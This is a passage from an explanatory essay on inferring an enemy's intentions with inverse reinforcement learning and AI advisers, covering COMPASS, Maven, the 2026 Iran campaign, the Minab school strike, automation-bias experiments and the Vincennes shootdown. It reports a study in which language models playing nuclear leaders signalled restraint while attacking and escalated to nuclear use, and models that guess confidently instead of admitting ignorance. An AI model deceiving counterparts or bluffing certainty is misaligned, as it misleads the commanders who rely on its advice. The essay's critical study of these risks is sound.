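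A deceiver also needs to know whether the deception is working. Singh's doctoral thesis, *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in counter-adversarial systems* (2025), studies inverse filtering, which lets one side estimate what its opponent believes about it. For example, a fighter pilot infers an anti-aircraft radar's estimate of the aircraft's position, then manoeuvres to avoid being hit by the gun.

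Suppose the gun's computer estimates that the aircraft is on its original course, but the pilot has moved 2 km to the right. If the computer corrects half of its error with each measurement, its next estimate will be about 1 km to the right of the original course. The pilot knows the aircraft's true position, so the pilot can predict the gun's aiming error and check the prediction against where the gun points. A pilot who thinks the computer corrects 80% of its error would predict an estimate 1.6 km to the right instead.

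Earlier methods assumed that the pilot knew exactly how the opponent's tracker worked, but Singh also develops methods that learn an unknown model from data. In some simulations in the thesis, a more advanced inverse filter did better even when it assumed the wrong tracker, but it needed more computing time.

### I model you modelling me

An analyst can model a crew, the crew can model the analyst's model of it, and the analyst can try to allow for that too. This reasoning could go on forever, so every method has to stop at some level.

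| Method | What it models | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | What the agent wants | The agent ignores the observer |
| Inverse filtering | What a tracker believes about its target | The tracker doesn't expect its target to model it |
| Inverse-inverse RL | The observer's test | The observer doesn't suspect masking |
| Non-cooperative IRL | The best play by both sides | Both sides accept the same list of intents and starting probabilities |

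Non-cooperative IRL avoids the endless chain of guesses about the other side's guesses. It assumes the attacker knows everything the defender knows, and the defender prepares for the worst case instead of guessing how the attacker thinks. The problem returns if the defender has secrets too, such as a hidden sensor.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) suggests a fallback for an agent that can model only a few levels of this reasoning. The agent compares its opponent's behaviour with its models' predictions. If they don't match, it assumes it doesn't understand the opponent and changes its policy. The paper acknowledges that an opponent who reasons more deeply can exploit this response. For instance, an enemy might behave strangely on purpose until staff grew tired of the alarms. A survey crew that copied fishing boats perfectly wouldn't trigger an alarm.

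### Allowing for a planted pattern

A skilled deceiver will try to supply a clear pattern that leads a warning program to assign a high probability to the wrong explanation. An analyst can allow for this by including deception among the possible explanations. Suppose the analyst splits the original 10% probability of surveying into 7% for a crew that surveys openly and 3% for one that imitates a fishing boat. After the same ten hours, the probability of surveying is about 3.4% instead of 0.2%. The probability never falls below 3.2%, however long the imitation continues.

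The drawback is that analysts can no longer use the track to clear an innocent boat. A perfectly disguised boat moves exactly like a fishing boat, so the remaining 3.2% comes entirely from the analyst's starting guess about how common disguises are. If that guess is too high, patrols will waste time on fishing boats. An analyst who suspects deception everywhere may also dismiss a real withdrawal as a trick.

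Independent evidence can distinguish a disguised survey ship from a fishing boat. A second radar wouldn't help, because it would record the same staged movements. In an invented example, aerial photographs show survey equipment on 60% of disguised survey ships and something that looks like it on 2% of fishing boats. One such photograph would raise the probability of surveying from about 3% to about 50%. But the flight costs money, and a crew that expects it can cover the equipment. A sensor the crew doesn't know about would be harder to fool, although acting on its data may reveal it.

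The analyst can also give more weight to actions that would take substantial resources to fake. An opponent can easily move a few trucks towards a border, but moving an army's fuel and field hospitals there makes them unavailable elsewhere. Such evidence often arrives late, and an opponent with ample resources may be willing to commit them to a convincing bluff. The analyst also needs to know what the opponent gives up by taking each action, which may be as uncertain as the opponent's aims.

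Sometimes deception limits what the opponent can achieve. If a survey needs seven hours above the cable, a crew that leaves after three to hide its purpose hasn't finished it, though it could come back later for the other four.

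## How close is this to the AI advisers that armed forces use now?

There is no public evidence that any armed force uses IRL in operations, either to infer an enemy's goals or to copy how a commander makes decisions, though a secret system could exist. Experiments so far have used simulators, staged attacks and old records. The software that armed forces are known to use instead gathers reports, identifies objects and drafts plans, increasingly with the help of language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text.

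### COMPASS

COMPASS, which DARPA (2018) announced in March of that year, was the best-documented attempt to give a US command a program that infers intent. It dealt with "gray zone" conflict, in which a state pursues undeclared aims slowly, through means such as propaganda and cyber attacks. COMPASS was supposed to clarify an adversary's intent by measuring the adversary's responses to various stimuli, much as the guard at the two ports learned by changing ports. According to Defense News' *DARPA to use artificial intelligence to help commanders in ‘gray zone’ conflicts*, the programme manager, Fotis Barlos, said in DARPA's announcement that the aim was to work out what the adversary wanted, then where, when and how it would act.

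In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Roff (2018) objected that the programme assumed rational adversaries and explicitly excluded theories about bias, irrationality and the limits of human thinking. This is the misspecification problem again. DARPA also wanted experts to supply the possible actions, states and benefits in advance, so their mistakes would carry over into the results. People were supposed to resolve any remaining ambiguity, but Roff doubted they could if they didn't understand how the software worked.

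In December 2019, staff at US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii spent three days trying out prototypes from three companies. According to DARPA (2020), they saw the equivalent of ten days of events involving four simulated actors and had to work out as early as possible what each one was doing. An Air Force colonel at the command praised the software's potential, but DARPA's announcement gives no figures for how often the participants were right or how long they took.

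Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, ran the formal evaluation. *The Grey Zone Test Range Integrated Urban Simulation Environment* (Kelic, Beyeler and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated city of about 480,000 people with its own electricity, food, fuel and transport. China, Russia, Somalia and the armed group al-Shabaab pursued their aims in this city in scripts that each covered a year. In one script, China wanted land for a naval base. The scripts also included concerts, storms and deliberately misleading news.

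Kelic and colleagues defined a goal as a state of the system that an actor tries to bring about. They reduced tens of thousands of variables to a few that an actor might care about, such as public support for the local government, and marked each combination of values as wanted or unwanted. This amounts to a reward function with only two values. Four teams' programs then had to estimate the probability of each possible goal for each actor. The programs also estimated strategies, which they could choose from a library.

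By the end of the simulated year, three of the four teams had met the programme's targets for accuracy and precision (the share of a program's positive answers that are right). They had also met the target for recall (the share of the right answers that a program finds) on at least one kind of hypothesis. However, Kelic and colleagues found no evidence that observing events during the year led to better hypotheses, except that recall tended to improve for some programs.

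They suggest two reasons. All the teams started with the same background information about the actors and their habits, and the programs may have given it too much weight. In that case, the good scores came mostly from information people had supplied beforehand. Alternatively, the events may not have contained enough information to identify the right hypotheses. Either would be a serious problem for a system that is supposed to infer intent from behaviour.

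The probes, COMPASS's most distinctive feature, didn't tend to improve the hypotheses. Kelic and colleagues attribute this to the teams having very little time to learn to use them, and don't conclude that probing is useless in general. The adversaries also seem to have followed fixed scripts, so a probe was unlikely to provoke a revealing response. More worryingly, the programs didn't detect that their probes weren't helping. Near a real border, a program with that flaw could keep recommending risky probes from which the commander learns nothing.

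DARPA planned to let the command test the prototypes on real data. DARPA's *Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios* now lists the programme as complete, and there is no public sign that any command adopted the software.

### Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main AI system in US military operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Maven now analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it stable, long-term funding.

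The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

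Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about military AI should specify the kind of system, because a criticism of one kind may not apply to another. This is good advice for Maven, which combines several kinds. According to Stanley, whose account appears in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merges information into a single picture of the battlefield, finds the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and generates courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Maven has also used Anthropic's language model Claude to analyse the data it collects, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). The Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out over limits on Claude's use.

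| Function | Question it helps to answer | Does it infer the enemy's goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | What is there? | No |
| Combining reports | Where is everything? | No |
| Matching units to targets | Who should strike? | No |
| Generating courses of action | How should they strike? | No, but a plan may assume one |
| Analysing data with a language model | What do the reports mean? | It may suggest one, without an explicit IRL calculation |

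Most of these functions deal with what Abbot Smith called capabilities, but an error in one of them can still ruin a judgement about intentions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The software may well have improved since then. But a goal-inference program that received its observations from a system with that error rate would often be interpreting the movements of misidentified objects, such as a lorry labelled as a tank.

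### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Harper reports that Stanley has said publicly that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day. The figure doesn't show how many of those targets Maven found, how many the military would have struck without it, or how many were correct. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help select targets but insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

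Press accounts give more detail but rely heavily on unnamed officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials described more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. People familiar with the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Planners can prepare targets well before a war, so a high rate of strikes alone doesn't prove that the checks were hurried, but these accounts describe a shortage of time during preparation too.

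Reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These accounts could both be partly right if journalists and officials mean different things by "target". A point of interest might become a target only after a person has reviewed it, or the two terms might mean practically the same thing. The public record doesn't show how much work people did between Claude's output and a strike.

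### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

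The Pentagon has not published a full explanation. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. What the public knows about the cause therefore comes mainly from leaks.

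According to all the leaked accounts, the military used outdated information. In March, a person familiar with the preliminary findings told the press that Central Command had taken the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. Commercial satellite images showed a wall separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018.

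A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them. But Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the analyst's system was not connected to the main targeting database. Officials involved in the investigation said that nobody on the teams that assess the risk to civilians reviewed the site before the attack. The Pentagon had cut those teams' staff.

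AI's role is less clear. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or selected the school by itself. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. Most later articles on the role of AI repeat Bloomberg's findings, so they add little independent support.

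Semafor's earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources who blamed people. It pointed out that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab site was fixed and already on file. The two accounts are compatible. People could have supplied the wrong information and then failed to check it because they thought the software would.

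Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such tools work only if they have access to the right records. A program that inferred goals from the same database would have had the same problem. If its model described the building as a military facility, it would have had to classify the arrival of hundreds of people every morning as some kind of military activity.

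### A relative of IRL inside language models

Language models do have a technical connection to IRL. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly tune it with human comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

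The language model then learns to produce answers that get high scores. The formula is the same one that gave the probabilities for the vessel, with answers in place of actions. Again, the data determine only the differences between scores.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues demonstrated the approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward would be hard to write by hand.

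Inverse reinforcement learning and the tuning of language models on human ratings both infer a reward from human choices. But a language model's reward model estimates what raters like in an answer, not what an Iranian general or a Chinese admiral wants. Raters who can't check whether an assessment of an enemy is true may prefer whichever sounds more certain, and tuning would then make the model sound certain more often. Developers also train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, but an enemy's intentions can rarely be checked this way.

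### When a language model suggests an intention

Suppose an officer asks a language model why an enemy battalion has stopped beside a river, and it replies that the battalion is preparing to cross. This may be a good answer, because the model has learned from a great deal of military history and doctrine and can suggest aims that nobody listed in advance. The PNNL program could not do this, since it was limited to four candidate cells.

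The model hasn't solved an explicit IRL problem, so the officer can't change the prior or beta and recalculate, as an analyst who doubted the result for the vessel could. The model must have relied on some assumptions about how armies behave, but they are spread across billions of numbers inside it. It can give reasons if the officer asks, but those reasons are also generated text and may omit whatever led to the answer.

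Staff can still test such a model from outside by removing the bridging equipment from the report, or changing the battalion's nationality, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model predicts a crossing when the battalion has no means to cross, it is probably relying on something other than the evidence.

They could also give the model a smaller job and do the rest of the calculation openly. Suppose the model estimates that a battalion would stop there 60% of the time if it were preparing to cross and 40% of the time if it were only resting. If staff think that one battalion in five in this position is preparing to cross, Bayes' rule gives:

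P(crossing) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

So resting is still more likely. All three inputs might be wrong, but a colleague can now argue with each of them.

### Crisis games and guessing

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models reason about opponents in simulated crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could promise restraint and still attack. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

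At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to give in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a deadline. A staff officer who wrote "we have until midnight" in a request might therefore get very different advice without realising why.

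These results don't show that a model advising a real commander would recommend nuclear strikes. The models were playing leaders in a game, with nobody's life at stake, and developers have released newer ones since. The games also had no human players, so the 95% doesn't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. The study is more useful as a reason to test any model on the kind of crisis staff plan to use it for, with several versions of the same request.

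Staff would also want to know how often a model guesses wrong instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. This means o4-mini guessed wrong on 99% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

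A buyer who looked only at the number of correct answers would have chosen o4-mini. OpenAI argues that many tests encourage guessing by scoring models this way, because a lucky guess earns a point and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Both models date from 2025, so staff would need to measure the rate again for whichever model they use now. The test also covered facts that someone could look up. A model's guess about why a battalion has stopped may sound just as sure, but the officer may not find out it was a guess until the battalion moves.

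## Do analysts and officers give machine advice the right weight?

An officer who gets a confident guess from a machine about why a battalion has stopped must still decide how much to rely on it. Calibrated trust means relying on advice about as much as its accuracy warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two ways of getting this wrong. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for following it.

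A single decision rarely shows which of these, if either, is going on. Suppose an analyst answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and a program does so 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the program are:

(0.85 × 0.3) ÷ (0.15 × 0.7) = 2.4, or a probability of 71%

When the analyst and the program disagree, the analyst should follow the program, although it will still be wrong in 29% of those cases. If the program were right only 60% of the time overall, it would be right in only 39% of disagreements, and the analyst should keep the original answer. The right weight therefore depends on the accuracy of both the analyst and the program. For judgements about an enemy's intentions, usually neither figure is known.

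### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured.

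In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested. In the remaining rounds, they got no advice. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still being tested.

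People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to relying on it, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and those with the most were in between. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The upper end of that curve is less informative than it seems. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, and those questions made up a fifth of the score for AI background. The rest came from how much people had heard about AI and used it, so someone could score high without understanding how AI goes wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make even obvious errors.

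### The West Point cadets

In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. The study provides the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military group.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
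| Changed their answer after advice from an adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(Another table in the results gives overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about double the rates used here. The researchers don't explain the difference, but cadets switched less on both measures.)

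Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser was described as tested, which barely affected the public. Neither group responded very differently to AI and human advisers. The researchers conclude that cadets' trust is better calibrated, and that military education and exposure to AI may help. They also conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

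That last conclusion doesn't hold up. The 44.4% is 229 rounds out of 516, and 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of them, or 258. A cadet could reject correct advice only after first giving a wrong answer. For all 229 to be real rejections, cadets would have had to start out wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those 258 rounds, after getting 77% right in practice. Most of the 229 must be rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, received matching advice, and kept the answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

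Correcting for this makes the cadets look better, if anything. If exactly half the advice was right, cadets changed a wrong answer to a right one about 30 times and a right answer to a wrong one 20 times. Members of the public made about 80 changes from wrong to right and 143 from right to wrong. The cadets changed too few answers to show that the advice helped them, but it clearly made the public less accurate.

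### Was it training?

The cadets were better at the task. They were right 77% of the time, while the public scored 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin, though the public may have improved after practice. Suppose a cadet and a member of the public both think the AI is right 60% of the time. By the earlier calculation, the AI has only a 31% chance of being right when it disagrees with the cadet, so the cadet should keep the original answer. The member of the public should switch, because the AI's chance is then 58%. Both people trust the AI equally and act sensibly, but the experiment would record more "automation bias" in the member of the public.

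The researchers tried to allow for this with a statistical model that included practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it. When the advice was wrong, the model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. So practice scores don't seem to explain the gap, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Background in AI made no detectable difference. That somewhat weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, but the model tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve like Horowitz and Kahn's.

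The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became ordinary tools in between. Although the researchers point out that the aircraft pictures hadn't changed, people's ideas about AI had. A member of the public who had caught a chatbot inventing facts might also have been more careful by 2025. The cadets all attended one American academy, West Point, while the public came from nine countries. Researchers could test cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate to find out whether West Point's training made the difference.

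Relying on the label is not necessarily good calibration either. In this experiment the label was uninformative, and cadets who trusted the "extensively tested" adviser more did not benefit. Real labels of this kind usually carry some information, but an adviser tested on clear photographs of aircraft may never have been tested on the question an officer is asking.

The biggest gap between the experiment and intelligence analysis is that participants identified aircraft, while analysts also have to judge intentions. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so participants couldn't be sure of the answer. Those rounds are closer to an analyst's problem, but the researchers reasonably excluded them from the comparison because they couldn't fairly call either choice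 a mistake. An analyst who is told that a general intends to attack has no picture guide. Cadets may have resisted bad advice because they could check it, in which case their resistance could disappear when there is nothing to check.

### The USS Vincennes

Air-defence crews have made mistakes of both kinds. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents involving the US Patriot missile system that killed three people in 2003. Errors in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

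On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes had accurate data but didn't use it, and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying some 290 people from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. The aircraft was in the air for about seven minutes, and the captain had known of it as a possible threat for less than four when he decided to fire.

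The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared what the ship's crew remembered with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily and sent a type of identification code that airliners use, though military aircraft can send it too. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

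The mistake began when an operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off but left a separate receiver pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The receiver picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he attributed it to the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer then had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late.

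In the last minute before the ship fired, another crew member repeatedly called out that the aircraft was losing altitude, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the report without looking at the same figures on the console directly in front of him. He later testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that a crew member convinced he was seeing an F-14 had unconsciously made the data fit that belief. Several of the crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but it was at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing. The inquiry concluded that one crew member's figure of 7,800 was the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the water.

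Algorithm aversion is too simple an explanation for this. The crew believed a colleague who had misreported the computer's altitude reading, and nobody considered the reading itself and rejected it. Aegis hadn't identified the aircraft as an airliner either, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the system was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. The first mistake came from trusting an electronic signal too readily.

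Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the report was decisive. He reasoned that the aircraft had left an airfield that fighters also used, was heading straight for the ship and hadn't answered repeated warnings, so the crew would have treated it as hostile even without the F-14 label.

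All three were judging their own side, and they didn't have the airliner's flight recorder. The captain of a nearby US ship, the Sides, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it wasn't a threat, which is some evidence against Crowe's view. But the aircraft wasn't flying towards his ship, and he wasn't in the middle of a gun battle.

A program that inferred the aircraft's intention might have done better or worse than the crew, depending on its inputs. It would have raised its estimate of the probability of an attack if it had used the military code attached to the wrong aircraft, and lowered it if it had taken the altitude directly from Aegis. Even with the lower estimate, somebody would have had to look at the screen and believe it over a colleague who was shouting the opposite.

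Fogarty doubted that anyone could do this job. He proposed a message telling Iran that no country's naval forces were "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight".

### What officers say would earn their trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who were more senior than the cadets. They answered questions about AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, but weren't using it at the time. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which presents people with hypothetical systems that differ in several ways at once and estimates how much each difference matters.

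The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when a human had some control and when there was international oversight. They tried to balance mission success against harm to civilians and soldiers. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. His earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a comparably powerful enemy.

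These preferences are sensible, but officers stated them in a questionnaire. An officer who says that human control matters might still accept every recommendation when tired. Some of the things that raised trust also aren't signs of accuracy. International oversight may be a good reason to approve of a system, but it doesn't make the system's estimate of an enemy general's plans more likely to be right.

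Lushenko also mentions that trust may be partly for show. Officers notice what their superiors use and praise. If a commander is enthusiastic about a program, a staff officer may find it easier to go along with its answer than to explain why it is wrong.

### Likelihood and confidence

How much weight people give to advice also depends on how it is worded. US intelligence agencies have a rule for this, Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and since amended. When analysts express a likelihood, they must use one of two sets of terms:

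| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive separates confidence from the likelihood of an event, such as an enemy attack. Confidence reflects the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse them.

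IRL makes this confusion especially easy. If a program gives a 69% probability that a vessel is surveying a cable, that figure is a likelihood and doesn't show whether the model is any good. The same 69% could come from three hours of loitering and a guessed beta, or from a year of data and a well-tested model. An analyst might reasonably have low confidence in the first estimate and high confidence in the second.

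Intelligence agencies have long struggled to express uncertainty. In January 1976, when the White House was unhappy with the intelligence it was getting, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines. Nearly forty years later, agencies were still looking for better methods. According to the US intelligence community's own National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of how well agencies expressed uncertainty and confidence, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

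Readers can misunderstand a probability term even when analysts follow the rules for using it. "Unlikely" covers everything from 20 to 45%, so a commander who takes it to mean 5% may leave a flank unguarded against an attack whose probability was as high as 45%. An agency could easily check for this by giving officers a report and asking them to write down the probability they think it conveys. Printing the number next to the word would also help, since "likely" covers a range from about 55 to 80%.

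The directive's scale also stops at 1% and 99%. The analyst who was fooled by a survey crew imitating a fishing boat calculated a 0.2% probability of surveying, and the directive has no term for a probability that low. The missing term might be a useful reason to ask whether a model of human intentions can ever justify such a small number.

### How to report an inferred goal

The directive contains nine standards for analysts' methods, and several apply directly to IRL. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives and identify indicators that would change the judgement if they appeared. They should also describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive them.

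The vessel example shows why a single probability isn't enough. The original calculation used a 10% starting probability that the vessel was surveying, a beta of 1, and three hours of observed loitering. The next table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| What changes | Probability of surveying | Directive's term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | Likely |
| The starting probability is 5% | 51% | Roughly even chance |
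| Beta is 0.3 | 21% | Unlikely |
| One engine fault caused all three hours of loitering | 23% | Unlikely |
| There is also a 5% starting probability that it is waiting for a berth | 52% | Roughly even chance |
| It loiters for two more hours | 94% | Very likely |
| It sails on for the next two hours | 23% | Unlikely |

(The berth calculation takes the 5% from fishing, and assumes that a waiting ship loiters as often as a survey ship.)

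The first five rows use the same track, but their terms range from "unlikely" to "likely". A report that gave only the first row would follow the directive's vocabulary but still mislead its reader. The last two rows suggest what to watch for, and a patrol aircraft might be able to check for it within a couple of hours.

An analyst could report the result like this:

> The vessel is likely surveying the cable (69%). The main alternative is that it is fishing, though it may also be waiting for a berth. We have low confidence in this judgement because it relies on three hours of track and an untested assumption about how consistently survey crews behave. If crews are less consistent than we assume, surveying is unlikely (21%). Surveying would become very likely if the vessel loitered for two more hours, and unlikely if it sailed on for two hours. We have not ruled out that the crew is disguising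 its behaviour.

If yesterday's report used a different beta, today's should mention that too. The directive requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, and a reader who sees "unlikely" become "likely" will naturally assume that the vessel's actions caused the change.

The analyst has to supply the confidence level. A program can rerun its calculation with other values of beta, but it can't determine from the track alone that nobody has checked beta against real survey crews. Software that printed "high confidence" whenever a probability passed 95% would be treating probability as confidence, which the directive is meant to prevent.

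More explanation doesn't always lead to better decisions. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Research on automation bias suggests that the most effective designs get people to question the output and check it independently. Analysts could, for example, write down their own estimate before they see the program's, as participants in the West Point experiment did. If the two estimates differ a lot, the analyst has a reason to find out which assumption caused the difference.

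The crew of the Vincennes had no time to read three paragraphs. A commander in that position could use perhaps one line, such as "attack unlikely, aircraft climbing". The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude in real time. Fogarty and Crowe both recommended changes to the display, and Crowe suggested that it show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. A program that estimates intentions could likewise show which way its estimate is moving and which observation moved it, so that an officer can check that observation.

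Armed forces could test such displays in exercises, where the opposing team's written orders record its intentions. Officers would estimate those intentions before and after seeing the program's advice, which would sometimes be wrong. Unlike the test with aircraft pictures, this would measure whether officers can tell good advice from bad without a guide to check it against.

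## Who checks the advice, and who answers when it is wrong?

In a hypothetical example, a warship is anchored off a busy port, and a program on board estimates what approaching boats intend to do. An open fishing boat 2 km away turns and heads straight for the ship at 30 knots, and will arrive in about two minutes. The program puts the probability of an attack at 90%. In fact, one of the fishermen is badly hurt, and the others are coming for help because they have seen that the ship has a helicopter.

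The program's arithmetic is correct. Its builders gave it two possible goals, attacking and passing by. They assumed that 1% of boats near the ship would be attackers, that nine in ten attackers would approach this way, and that only one passing boat in a thousand would:

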